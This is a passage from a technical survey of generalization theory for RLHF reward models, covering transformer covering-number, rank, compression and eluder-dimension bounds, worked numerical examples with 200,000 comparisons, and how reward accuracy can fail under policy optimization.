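### Sequence length, rank and depth

For m texts of T tokens, the deep-network bound of Edelman and colleagues has the form

log N_cov(ε) ≲ (C₂L_σ)^O(L) · d² · B_w² · C_∞² · log(mT) / ε²,

where C₂ limits the spectral norms, C_∞ limits the lengths of individual rows or columns of the matrices, and B_w limits the length of w. The log(mT) appears because their linear cover has to be accurate on each of the mT token vectors in the data. Trauger and Tewari cover the matrix itself, as in the random-draw argument, so neither m nor T appears. The numerical gain is small. With 400,000 responses, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises log(mT) from about 20 to 24. Edelman and colleagues warn that training the positional embeddings, which tell the network where each token is, could make the dependence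 on T linear.

Both papers test the dependence on length with small synthetic tasks. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers to compute the AND of three hidden bits in a longer string, and the number of examples needed grew more slowly than the length of the string. Trauger and Tewari trained a one-layer transformer on 300 strings of 20 to 200 bits, where the label was the majority value of nine hidden positions. Neither the gap between training and validation loss nor the total size of the weights showed a trend with length. These results support the predicted scaling, but they don't show whether the bound is informative for a language model.

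The norms can also depend implicitly on width. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has B = 4,096, so B² is about 17 million before any factor for depth.

Covering numbers can also be bounded using the rank of the weight matrices. A d × k matrix of rank r has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom. In *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, Truong (2024) proves that the log covering number for such matrices is at most that number times log(C·B_x·B_w/ε), where B_x and B_w bound the input length and the spectral norm. His final bounds for transformers cover one layer. At each scale ε, they use the smaller of a rank-based bound and a norm-based bound, and the rank-based bound is smaller once ε is small. Truong acknowledges that trained matrices usually have full rank and suggests dropping the small singular values, which introduces an error proportional to the largest one dropped.

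Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, extend this idea to many layers. They split each matrix into a low-rank part with large singular values and a remainder with a small norm, and cover the two parts differently. An exponent q between 0 and 2 sets the balance, and q can be chosen separately for each matrix after training. At q = 0 the measure of size is the rank, and the exponential factor in depth disappears. For rank r, their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is then of order √(rLd/n), up to logarithms. With r = 64, L = 32, d = 4,096 and n = 200,000, this is about 6.5, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. If we limit only the spectral norms, r becomes d and the bound rises to about 52. It then depends on Ld², roughly the number of weights, as a parameter-counting bound would.

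Sakai and Imaizumi also compute the leading factors of their bound on BERT Miniatures, a set of small pretrained language models. These factors grow more slowly with depth and width than those of the older norm-based bound. The best choice was q = 0 for every matrix in every model, partly because each attention head's matrices have rank at most 64. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the absolute bounds to be vacuous at this scale. Their theory omits residual connections and multiple attention heads, which are both standard in transformers.

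To get a faster rate, *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk (the expected loss beyond the best achievable) by a multiple of log N_cov(δ)/n plus terms for the scale δ and the network's approximation error. The rate is nearly 1/n when log N_cov grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, as it does for matrices of limited rank. The paper's norm-based theorem appears to take one logarithm too many. It uses log((γ + η)³/δ²) as the log covering number, where γ and η combine the norms of the layers, but the corresponding (γ + η)³/δ² in Trauger and Tewari's theorem is already the log covering number. Without the extra logarithm, the best choice of δ gives a rate of n^(−1/3). The likelihood argument for preferences already has the 1/n factor, since it bounds the squared error by a multiple of log N_br/n, and a 1/n rate does not make the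 reward class any smaller.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) restricts the data instead. If the next token can depend in any way on the previous two, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion contexts to learn separately. The paper therefore assumes that next-token probabilities combine a language-wide pattern with a hidden context for each document, and that both depend on embeddings that place similar tokens close together. Its risk bound depends on the architecture, the vocabulary size, and the number and length of documents. A version for rewards would need a similar assumption about how preferences vary with the text.

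Another approach, bounding the VC dimension, needs no limits on norms or precision. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed architecture and inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order T⁴, and constructs transformers for which it is at least of order T. The proof of the upper bound rewrites the network as a system of polynomial and exponential equations and bounds how many separate pieces the solution set can have. That bound squares the number of exponentials, which is of order T² because attention contributes one for every pair of tokens.

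Rewards are real numbers, so we need the pseudo-dimension, which is the VC dimension of the questions "is r(x) above t?" for all thresholds t. The threshold adds only one term to the equations, so the same argument should give a bound of the same order. That bound would be too large to be useful. The number of exponentials also grows with the number of parameters, and for a model with billions of parameters, the square of the parameter count alone exceeds 10¹⁸, before we count any tokens.

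The main dependencies are as follows, for the log covering number except in the last row.

| Result | Depth | Norms | Rank | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Theory of Transformers* | two layers | inside the logarithm | not used | inside the logarithm |
| Edelman and colleagues | exponential | squared | not used | log T |
| Trauger and Tewari | exponential | squared | not used | none |
| Truong, rank count | one layer | inside the logarithm | about proportional | none |
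| Sakai and Imaizumi, q = 0 | proportional | spectral norms held constant | proportional | log T |
| Dooley and colleagues, VC dimension | in the constant | none | not used | at most T⁴ |

### A transformer's confidence set with 200,000 comparisons

A reward that gives every response a score of zero predicts 50% for every comparison, so with n = 200,000 comparisons its log-likelihood is −n · log 2, about −139,000. No reward has a log-likelihood above zero, so a confidence set with a radius above 139,000 contains the zero reward whatever people preferred.

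If we set the constants to 1 and use log n ≈ 12.2 as the logarithmic factor, p free parameters give a radius of about 12.2p:

| Trained part | Free parameters | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 9 billion | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Break-even | 11,000 | 139,000 |
| Linear head on a frozen embedding | 4,096 | 50,000 |

At a radius of 10¹¹, the set excludes no reward functions. It allows an average loss of about 500,000 per comparison, but if rewards lie between 0 and 10, the loss on one comparison cannot exceed about 10, so even a reward function that reverses every true preference stays in the set. Excluding even the zero reward function would take about 350 billion comparisons.

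As a result, a pessimistic planner such as FREEHAND can return the policy that generated the reference data. Under the zero reward, every policy is exactly as good as the reference, so no policy's worst-case advantage over the reference can be positive. The policy that generated the reference data has zero advantage under every reward, so its worst case is as good as any other policy's. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any improvement over that policy.

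The norm-based count does worse here. Its log cover has the form A/ε², so brackets of width 1/n would give a radius of 4An², or 1.6 × 10¹¹ even for A = 1. Wider brackets reduce the radius. With width ε, the likelihood argument gives nε + log(N_br(ε)/δ), which is about 3A^(1/3)n^(2/3) at the best ε, ignoring log(1/δ). This radius excludes the zero reward only if A is below about 2,500, but a single identity matrix of width 4,096 already gives an A of about 290 million. The depth factor of 2 × 10⁴³ alone would give a radius of about 3 × 10¹⁸, far above the 10¹¹ from parameter counting.

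A tighter bound on the covering number could not fix this as long as the class includes every setting of the weights. Suppose each of the 200,000 labels matches the true preference with probability 75%. The true reward then has a log-likelihood of about −112,000. If the network can fit all the labels confidently, including the noisy ones, the best log-likelihood is close to zero. A set that contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed radius of the best fit must then have a radius of at least 112,000 to include the true reward.

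With this noise, the linear head's radius of 50,000 is also too large to exclude the zero reward from the confidence set. When preferences hold 75% of the time, the true reward's log-likelihood exceeds the zero reward's by only about 26,000. Preferences would have to hold about 84% of the time to exclude the zero reward. The break-even of 11,000 parameters assumes a model that predicts every label perfectly, and it falls to about 2,100 when preferences hold 75% of the time. Bounds designed for linear rewards, such as that of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, are tighter than the bound from this general count.

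### Making the class smaller

The most direct remedy is to freeze the backbone, meaning all of the network except its output layer, and train only a linear head on the final embedding. This reduces the count to 4,096 and keeps the eluder dimension manageable. The features must not depend on the comparisons used to fit the head, so fine-tuning the backbone on those comparisons invalidates the count. Choosing the best of 1,000 ready-made backbones adds only log 1,000, about 7, to the radius.

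The guarantee then assumes that the true reward is linear in the frozen features, up to a shift for each prompt. Suppose people like jokes in replies to casual prompts and dislike them in replies to formal ones, and the embedding has one feature for the prompt's formality and another for jokes. The formality feature cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so a linear head gives jokes the same weight for every prompt. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and the preferences equally strong, the best fit ignores jokes, however much data we collect. An additional feature for "joke in a formal context" would solve the problem, but we can't determine from the theorem whether the embedding has one.

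Training the whole network makes the assumption easier to satisfy. In a related setting, where the network learns a task from examples in its prompt, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can learn the best predictor to any desired accuracy. But the larger class also has a larger covering number.

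Low-rank adapters keep each pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and train a change Δ of rank at most r. Because W₀ only adds a fixed amount to the output of the linear map, we can apply Truong's rank count to Δ alone. A rank-1 change to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom, which is close to the break-even point. Rank-16 changes to two such matrices in each of 32 layers have about 8.4 million, which gives a radius of about 10⁸, more than 700 times too large. Adapters cut the count a thousandfold compared with training nine billion weights, but the set still excludes almost nothing. They also require that some low-rank change to the pretrained network produces the true reward. Compression bounds can reduce the parameter count further by describing the change in the weights more briefly.

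We can also limit how far the weights move. The random-draw argument works for W₀ + Δ if B measures only the entries of Δ, so a large pretrained matrix does not increase the covering bound in the linear step. To exclude the zero reward with one matrix of width 4,096 and no amplification, the absolute changes must add up to less than about 12, an average of less than one millionth per entry. In a deep network the limit is much tighter, because the amplification factors depend on the full matrices W₀ + Δ. This approach assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the pretrained weights. We must also fix that distance before looking at the data or take a union bound over several distances. A union bound over 1,000 distances again adds only about 7 to the radius.

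## Generalization bounds and measured preference accuracy

We can assume only that the true reward is smooth, rather than that it lies in a small class, and choose a network large enough to approximate it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*.

### Smoothness in place of realizability

Luo and colleagues fit a fully connected network to N comparisons by maximum likelihood. They treat a prompt as a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and they fix the list of possible responses. The reward for each response is a smooth function of the prompt, with a smoothness parameter β that is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded.

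Let ℓ(r) be the expected log-likelihood of reward r on one new comparison, and ℓ̂(r) its average on the data. The fitted reward r̂ then satisfies

ℓ(r⋆) − ℓ(r̂) ≤ 2 · max over r of |ℓ(r) − ℓ̂(r)| + min over r of [ℓ(r⋆) − ℓ(r)],

where both r range over the network's reward class. The first term is the stochastic error, which comes from having a finite sample and grows with the network. The second is the approximation error, the shortfall of the best reward the network can express. It is zero under realizability, and otherwise it shrinks as the network grows. With a depth of about √N, both terms fall like N^(−β/(d+2β)), up to logarithms.

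An error in the reward only matters if it changes which response comes out on top. Luo and colleagues therefore add a margin condition, which limits how often preferences are close. For any response other than the best one, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). For example, suppose there are two responses and the better one's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Then 10% of prompts fall within 5 points of an even split, and the condition holds with α = 1/2. Setting α = 0 removes the condition, and values near 1 mean that close calls almost never happen. The suboptimality of always picking the highest-scoring response, which the paper calls regret, then scales as

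N^(−β/[(d+2β)(3−2α)]).

With d = 10, β = 2 and α = 0, the exponent is 1/21, so halving the bound takes about two million times more data. With d = 4,096, the width of a common text embedding, the exponent is 1/6,150, and halving the bound takes 2^6150 times more data, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The full theorem also contains a factor of (log N)^(2/3) at α = 0. With d = 4,096, this factor grows faster than the power of N shrinks until N reaches e^4100, so more comparisons make the main term of the bound larger for any dataset that could exist.

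The rate is this slow because it must hold for even the hardest smooth reward, whose values at some prompts are little help in predicting its values at others. The network's depth must grow by a factor of about 2^1024 to halve the approximation error at d = 4,096.

The exponent is partly due to a loose step in the proof. If r̂ is highest for the wrong response, the loss in true reward is at most the sum of r̂'s errors on that response and the best one. The suboptimality is therefore at most √2 times the root-mean-square error, with squared errors summed over responses. This argument changes the factor 1/(3−2α) in the exponent to 1/2, which improves the bound when α < 1/2. At α = 0, halving the bound would still take 2^4100 times more data.

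Real text embeddings may occupy far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, but Luo and colleagues give no version of the theorem for that case. They assume that prompts have a probability density over all d coordinates, which rules out data confined to a lower-dimensional surface. If the same rate held with 20 dimensions instead of 4,096, halving the bound would take 2^36 (about 69 billion) times as much data.

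The fixed list of responses is another obstacle to applying the error bound to language models. The bound depends on a graph with one node per response and a link between any two responses that are compared in the data. It is inversely proportional to a measure of how well connected the graph is, and that measure is zero if any response is never compared. Almost all possible texts are never compared, so the bound is infinite unless we first reduce the responses to a short list.

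The paper's experiments use d = 10, two responses and a sinusoidal reward, with 16,384 training comparisons and 50 repetitions of each setting. As the networks grow from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep, suboptimality first falls and then rises, with a broad flat region near the minimum. This matches the predicted trade-off between the two errors. The experiments don't test the rate, because N stays fixed. The networks are also far smaller than those in the theorem, which for β = 2 would be about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep.

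In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replace the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. Suboptimality rises as more comparisons are replaced, which they interpret as support for the claim that clear preferences matter. But the margin condition concerns the true preferences, and the replacement labels don't depend on the true reward, so the experiment mainly measures the effect of noisy labels.

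### Bounds based on compression

The union bound over 1,000 candidates gave each one an equal share of the failure probability δ. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow unequal shares. Before seeing the data, we give every possible model h a weight P(h), where the weights sum to at most 1, and allow the bound for h to fail with probability δ · P(h). A compression bound gives the largest weights to the models with the shortest descriptions. If a fixed decoder can rebuild h from C bits, h gets a weight of about 2^(−C).

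For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true error exceeds the error measured on m independent comparisons by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Here the error is the share of comparisons that the model ranks the wrong way round. Setting this probability equal to δ · P(h) and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all models at once,

true error ≤ training error + √( (C · log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

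The 2 log C term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the description ends. This penalty depends on the trained model, whereas a covering-number bound depends on everything the architecture could express. The pretrained weights add nothing to C if they were trained without the comparisons, because only the change from those weights needs to be described.

With 200,000 comparisons and δ = 5%, the penalty is below 20 points only if C is below about 23,000 bits (less than 3 kilobytes), which is about nine comparisons per bit. The table gives the penalty for several ways of storing a reward model.

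| What the description contains | Bits | Penalty with 200,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, 16 bits each | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 50,000 points |
| Rank-16 adapters, 8.4 million weights, 16 bits each | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1,500 points |
| Linear head, 4,096 weights, 16 bits each | 66,000 | 34 points |
| Linear head, 4,096 weights, five possible values each | 9,500 | 13 points |

If a reward model ranks every training comparison correctly, its bound guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only when the penalty is below 50 percentage points. The two linear heads have penalties below 50 points, but they will also make some training errors, which the bound adds to the penalty.

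### Numerical bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first non-vacuous compression bounds for pretrained language models, some with more than 800 million parameters. They treated each document as one independent example and restricted training so that a short list of numbers determined all the weights. Because the log-likelihood loss is unbounded, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which caps the loss on any token.

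*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the compressed models behind the earlier document-level bounds wrote ungrammatical text. It counts tokens instead of documents, using an inequality that allows dependence between tokens, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B. At 2 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion bits, but the training set has 1.2 trillion tokens, again roughly nine per bit. No preference dataset is anywhere near that size. The token-level guarantee is also narrower, since it covers new next tokens only in contexts that occurred in the training data.

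The 2026 bounds of Zhu and colleagues for tasks with automatically checkable answers are closer to preference learning, because they concern a pretrained model that further training has changed. Let R be the expected accuracy on new prompts and R̂ the accuracy on m training prompts with n sampled answers each. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C · log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

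The term 1/√n accounts for the randomness of the model's answers. The proof handles this randomness by treating each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise drawn in advance.

Zhu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher with ordinary low-rank adapters. They then trained a student to imitate it while changing only 3,984 numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. Describing the student takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The bound depends only on the final student, so the size of the teacher's adapters doesn't affect it. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. When they instead used a standard rank-1 adapter on the same model, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding.

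We can check their result for mathematics problems by hand. With 7,726 bits, 456,285 problems and 64 answers per problem, the penalty is about 8.6 points. Estimating R̂ from a sample of 4,096 problems adds 2.2 points. The total of about 11 points matches the upper end of the range they report for the gap between the bound and measured accuracy.

If the changes training makes to a reward model fit into 7,726 bits, the bound's penalty would be about 12 percentage points with 200,000 comparisons. The penalty is almost as small for a coarse linear head on a frozen backbone. If such a head ranked 75% of the training comparisons correctly, the bound would guarantee about 62% accuracy on new ones. Nobody appears to have published a numerical bound of this kind for a reward model trained on human preferences.

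*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a PAC-Bayes theorem about preference error. The paper's reward model computes a score from two sets of random hidden variables. One set gives the importance of objectives such as honesty and helpfulness for the prompt, and the other describes the response. The theorem bounds the true error by the training error plus roughly √(k/2), where k is the KL divergence between the fitted distribution of the hidden variables and a fixed prior, averaged over the comparisons. Because k is an average, more data need not reduce it.

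This bound is vacuous because it is at least 50% for every dataset, however well the reward model performs. Under the prior, the hidden variables of the two responses have the same distribution, so the model ranks them wrongly at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from the prior to a distribution at KL divergence k changes the probability of any event by at most √(k/2). The training error is therefore at least 1/2 − √(k/2), and adding the penalty brings the bound to at least 1/2.

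In robotics-style tasks, human labels can be so scarce that learners generate their own. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates new pairs of trajectories, labels them with the reward model, and keeps the pairs on which several reward models are confident and agree. The paper also derives a generalization bound to analyze what affects the reward's accuracy. In a compression bound like the one above, m could count only the human labels, because the reward model's labels are not independent observations of what people prefer.

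### What a held-out test certifies

We can certify the accuracy of a trained reward model much more easily by testing it on comparisons that played no part in training. The model is then fixed before the test, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, without a union bound. With 2,000 held-out pairs, the measured accuracy is within

√( log(2/0.05) / (2 · 2,000) ) ≈ 0.03

of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. This margin of 3 points is the same for a linear head and for a transformer with nine billion trained weights. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own setting, in which the compression term disappears once the test data are independent of the choice of model. To get a 3-point penalty from 200,000 training comparisons, a compression bound would need a description of about 500 bits.

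The test pairs must be independent and come from the distribution we care about. If developers use the same 2,000 pairs to pick the best of 1,000 saved versions of a model, the union bound widens the margin to about 5 points.

Bounds based on the reward class therefore need a use other than certifying one finished model. They hold for all rewards in the class at once, as pessimistic planning requires, whereas a held-out score for r̂ does not show which other rewards fit the data equally well. Before anyone has trained a model, these bounds can also indicate how many comparisons to collect.

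### Measured accuracy and human agreement

Measured accuracies are far better than we would expect from the class-based theorems. In the VRM paper, Liu and colleagues trained reward models from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 annotations. On a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback, their conventional reward model ranked 89.0% of pairs correctly and VRM ranked 92.4%. On the original RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, the conventional model scored 94% on chat but only 77% on safety, and VRM scored 97% and 85%.

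The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2 in 2025, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. The format alone could explain much of the drop. Most questions ask for the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. A model that prefers the best response to each alternative 90% of the time would pick it out of four about 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

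People often disagree about which response is better. In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels were not used in training with about 70% accuracy.

If two people agree on 73% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 73% and about 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. Suppose that on every comparison the same fraction p of people prefer the more popular response. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the popular response is right with probability p. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a p of about 84%. At the other extreme, people are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and the maximum accuracy is 73%. Without repeated labels for the same pairs, we can't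 tell where in this range the maximum lies.

The 92% accuracy on UltraFeedback is above this range, but GPT-4 rather than people supplied the annotations, and a single model can be more consistent than a group of people. The figure mostly shows that one model can learn to reproduce another's judgments.

### Why accuracy can fail after optimization

A held-out test covers responses like those in the data, but training a policy on the reward changes which responses appear. Suppose that 1% of the responses in the data contain a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores above every unflawed response. About 2% of test pairs include such a response, so misranking all of them lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, which a test with a 3-point margin might not reveal. But if a policy draws 100 responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score, it will return a flawed response for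 63% of prompts, because that is how often at least one of the 100 has the flaw.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect of such a shift. Let p_train be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained, and p_π the distribution under the new policy π. For rewards between 0 and 1,

|J(π; r̂) − J(π; r⋆)| ≤ C_χ · √( E_train[(r̂ − r⋆)²] ), where C_χ = √( E_train[(p_π / p_train)²] ).

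The left side is the gap between the average score and the average true reward. The bound follows from writing the average error under the policy as an average over the training distribution, weighted by the ratio p_π / p_train, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. C_χ is another kind of coverage coefficient. It equals 1 if the policy's distribution matches the training distribution and is infinite if the policy produces responses that never occur in the training distribution.

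For the policy that keeps the highest-scoring of k responses, C_χ is k/√(2k − 1), assuming no ties and the same prompts as in training. If the typical error is 0.1 on the training distribution, the average score can be off by at most 0.29 for k = 16. For k = 200, the bound is vacuous because it reaches 1. Small changes to each token also compound over a long response. If every token independently contributes a factor of 1.05 to the average squared ratio, C_χ is about 130 after 200 tokens. A shift in the prompts can multiply C_χ further.

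The full bound of Tang and colleagues also contains a sampling error and an error from capping extreme values of the KL penalty, a common way to stabilize training. Scoring more prompts and responses with the same reward model reduces only the sampling error. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* assumes that the true rewards are available during policy training, so its n^(−1/2) rate does not account for errors in a learned reward. The rate describes how well the policy generalizes from n training prompts to new prompts.

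We also cannot put held-out accuracy into the bound. The error inside the square root depends on the reward's values, while accuracy depends only on their order. Tang and colleagues note that pairwise labels typically do not reveal these values. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged, but with the same KL penalty, the optimal policy then differs little from the reference policy. A model can also lose accuracy on pairs of nearly equal quality, where mistakes do little harm.

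The VRM experiments show that accuracy and policy quality can be only loosely related. Liu and colleagues compared two policies trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to several trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. WPO and Selective DPO are two of the direct methods, and their ranking accuracy is presumably computed from the trained policy's own probabilities. The win rates below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on two benchmarks, judged by GPT-4o.

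| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback-Cleaned | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | 54.7% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| Selective DPO | 82.3% | 38.0% | 51.7% |
| PPO, conventional reward model | 89.0% | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| PPO, VRM | 92.4% | 45.3% | 65.5% |

WPO's accuracy in ranking pairs is only slightly above chance, yet its policy beats those of two methods with far higher accuracy. Because these methods differ in much more than accuracy, the two PPO rows are the fairest comparison, and there the more accurate reward model gives the better policy. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, switching to VRM raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 60.4% to 84.0% but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 55.3% to 52.0%.

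Tang and colleagues suggest collecting comparisons closer to what the current policy produces, which lowers C_χ directly. They do not derive how many such comparisons a learner would need.

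## How eluder dimension bounds the cost of exploration

When a learner collects comparisons from its current policy, each new reward estimate changes which responses it compares next. The confidence set limits the average error only on pairs like those already compared. Its members can agree closely on those pairs and still disagree about an untried response.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. People like one of them (reward 1) and are indifferent among the rest (reward 0). The reward class contains one candidate for each possible favorite, so the logarithm of its size is 6.9. A random pair of responses includes the favorite 0.2% of the time, so a model that always predicts 50% is correct on 99.8% of pairs. But finding the favorite takes about 500 attempts on average, even if the learner sees the exact reward of every response it tries. Doubling the number of responses doubles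 the average search time but adds only 0.7 to the logarithm.

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) uses an example of this kind to show that a function class can be easy to predict but hard to explore. The class has VC dimension 1, so a learner needs only a small number of samples to predict well, regardless of the number of options. But the regret of posterior sampling, an algorithm that draws a plausible function at random and acts as if it were the true one, grows in proportion to the number of options.

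### Independence and eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced a measure of this second difficulty. Let F be a class of functions, whose inputs may be single responses or pairs. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and f′ with

√( Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε, but |f(x) − f′(x)| > ε.

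An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in F nearly agree on all of those inputs but still disagree at x. Otherwise, x is ε-dependent on them. The eluder dimension dim_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it. Because the definition allows any ε′ ≥ ε, choosing a smaller ε can't reduce the dimension.

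An input that has already appeared is always dependent on the earlier inputs, so the eluder dimension is never larger than the number of possible inputs. The class with one favorite response has an eluder dimension close to that limit. After 600 failed attempts, two candidates with untried favorites still agree on all 600 responses, but they disagree about the next response if it is the favorite under one of them.

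### Linear rewards with two features

Consider rewards θ · φ with two features, where θ and φ both have length at most 1, and let ε = 0.1. The difference between two rewards is v · φ, where v has length at most 2. If the first two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each is independent of the inputs before it, because those inputs don't restrict v along its axis. Two rewards that nearly agree on both inputs have v₁² + v₂² ≤ 0.01, so v has length at most 0.1. The rewards then differ by at most 0.1 on any third input, so this sequence ends after two inputs.

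We can build a longer sequence by starting with short feature vectors. An input (s, 0) is independent of earlier inputs on the same axis if s is above 0.05 and s² is larger than the sum of their squared lengths. Ten inputs with lengths just above 0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.80 meet both conditions, and an eleventh would have to be longer than 1. Ten more on the second axis bring the total to 20. A short input limits v only loosely, so a longer input in the same direction can still give an unexpected result. Halving ε allows about two more inputs per axis, so the length of such sequences grows like the number of features times log(1/ε).

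Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, prove an upper bound of the same form. For linear functions with p features, where weights have length at most C_θ and features have length at most C_φ,

dim_E(F, ε) ≤ 3p · (e/(e − 1)) · log[3(1 + (2C_φC_θ/ε)²)] + 1.

For the two-feature example this gives 68, compared with the 20 inputs we found by hand.

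The logistic curve makes preference probabilities nonlinear in the features. For an increasing link function, Chen and colleagues give a bound on the eluder dimension of order d · r² · log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and r is the ratio between the link's steepest and flattest slopes. The ratio matters because a learner that has seen comparisons where the curve is flat can still be far off in predicting one where it is steeper. Under the Bradley–Terry model, r² is about 1.6 when reward gaps are at most 1 and about 1,400 when they can be as large as 5.

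### From optimism to a sum of widths

To see how the eluder dimension enters a regret bound, suppose first that in each of T rounds the learner picks one input and sees its reward plus noise. Let F_t be the set of functions whose squared differences from the least-squares fit sum to at most β over earlier inputs. The width w_t(x) is the largest difference at x between any two functions in F_t.

An optimistic learner assigns each input an optimistic value, the highest that any function in F_t gives it, and picks the input where this value is largest. Suppose the true function f⋆ is in F_t. Then the optimistic value of the chosen input x_t is at least the true value of the best input. The loss in round t is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic and true values of x_t, which is at most w_t(x_t). So the loss can be large only when the learner is very uncertain about x_t, and the learner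 then gets data at x_t.

*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) applies the same argument to tasks with many actions per episode. The regret over K episodes is at most twice the sum of the exploration bonuses over all steps, plus a term of order √K for random transitions.

It remains to show that large widths are rare. If w_t(x_t) is above ε, two functions f and f′ in F_t differ by more than ε at x_t. Both are close to the least-squares fit on earlier inputs, so by the triangle inequality their squared differences on those inputs add up to at most 4β. If x_t is ε-dependent on several non-overlapping groups of earlier inputs, the squared differences within each group must add up to more than ε², since otherwise f and f′ would differ by at most ε at x_t. So there are fewer than 4β/ε² such groups.

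Now take the m rounds with widths above ε, write d for the eluder dimension, and sort the inputs into groups in order of appearance. Each input goes into a group whose current members it is independent of. A group can hold at most d inputs, so if we have fewer than m/d groups, some input must be dependent on all of them. Together with the previous limit, this gives

m ≤ (4β/ε² + 1) · d.

Osband and Van Roy then sort the widths from largest to smallest. The count implies that the k-th largest is at most √(4βd/(k − d)) once k is above d. The first d can be as large as C, the range of the functions, and widths below 1/T add at most 1 in total. With one input per round and the eluder dimension taken at scale 1/T, the sum is

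Σ_t w_t(x_t) ≤ 1 + C·d + 4√(β · d · T).

Since β is proportional to the log covering number, the regret is of order √(eluder dimension × log covering number × rounds). A small covering number means that past data give accurate reward estimates for the inputs already seen, and a small eluder dimension means that the estimate for the next input is usually accurate too.

### How PbOP chooses comparisons

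With preferences, the learner never sees the reward of a single trajectory, so it can't rank trajectories by an optimistic reward in the same way. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning), instead learns a function T(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂, without assuming that a reward generates it.

The analysis requires a policy π⋆ that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang, Liu and Jin point out that such a policy always exists if policies can be random. For example, when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with equal strength, a policy that chooses each a third of the time wins half the time against any other policy.

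Each episode of PbOP has the following steps:

1. Fit T̂ to past comparisons by least squares, and fit a model of the environment's transitions to past trajectories.
2. Form a confidence set around each fit. For preferences, the sum of squared differences from T̂ on past pairs can be at most β = 8 log(2K · N_cov(1/K)/δ).
3. Give each pair of trajectories a bonus equal to the width of the preference set at that pair, plus the transition bonuses along both trajectories.
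4. Keep every policy that no other policy clearly beats. A policy stays if, against each opponent, its estimated chance of winning plus the expected bonus is at least 1/2.
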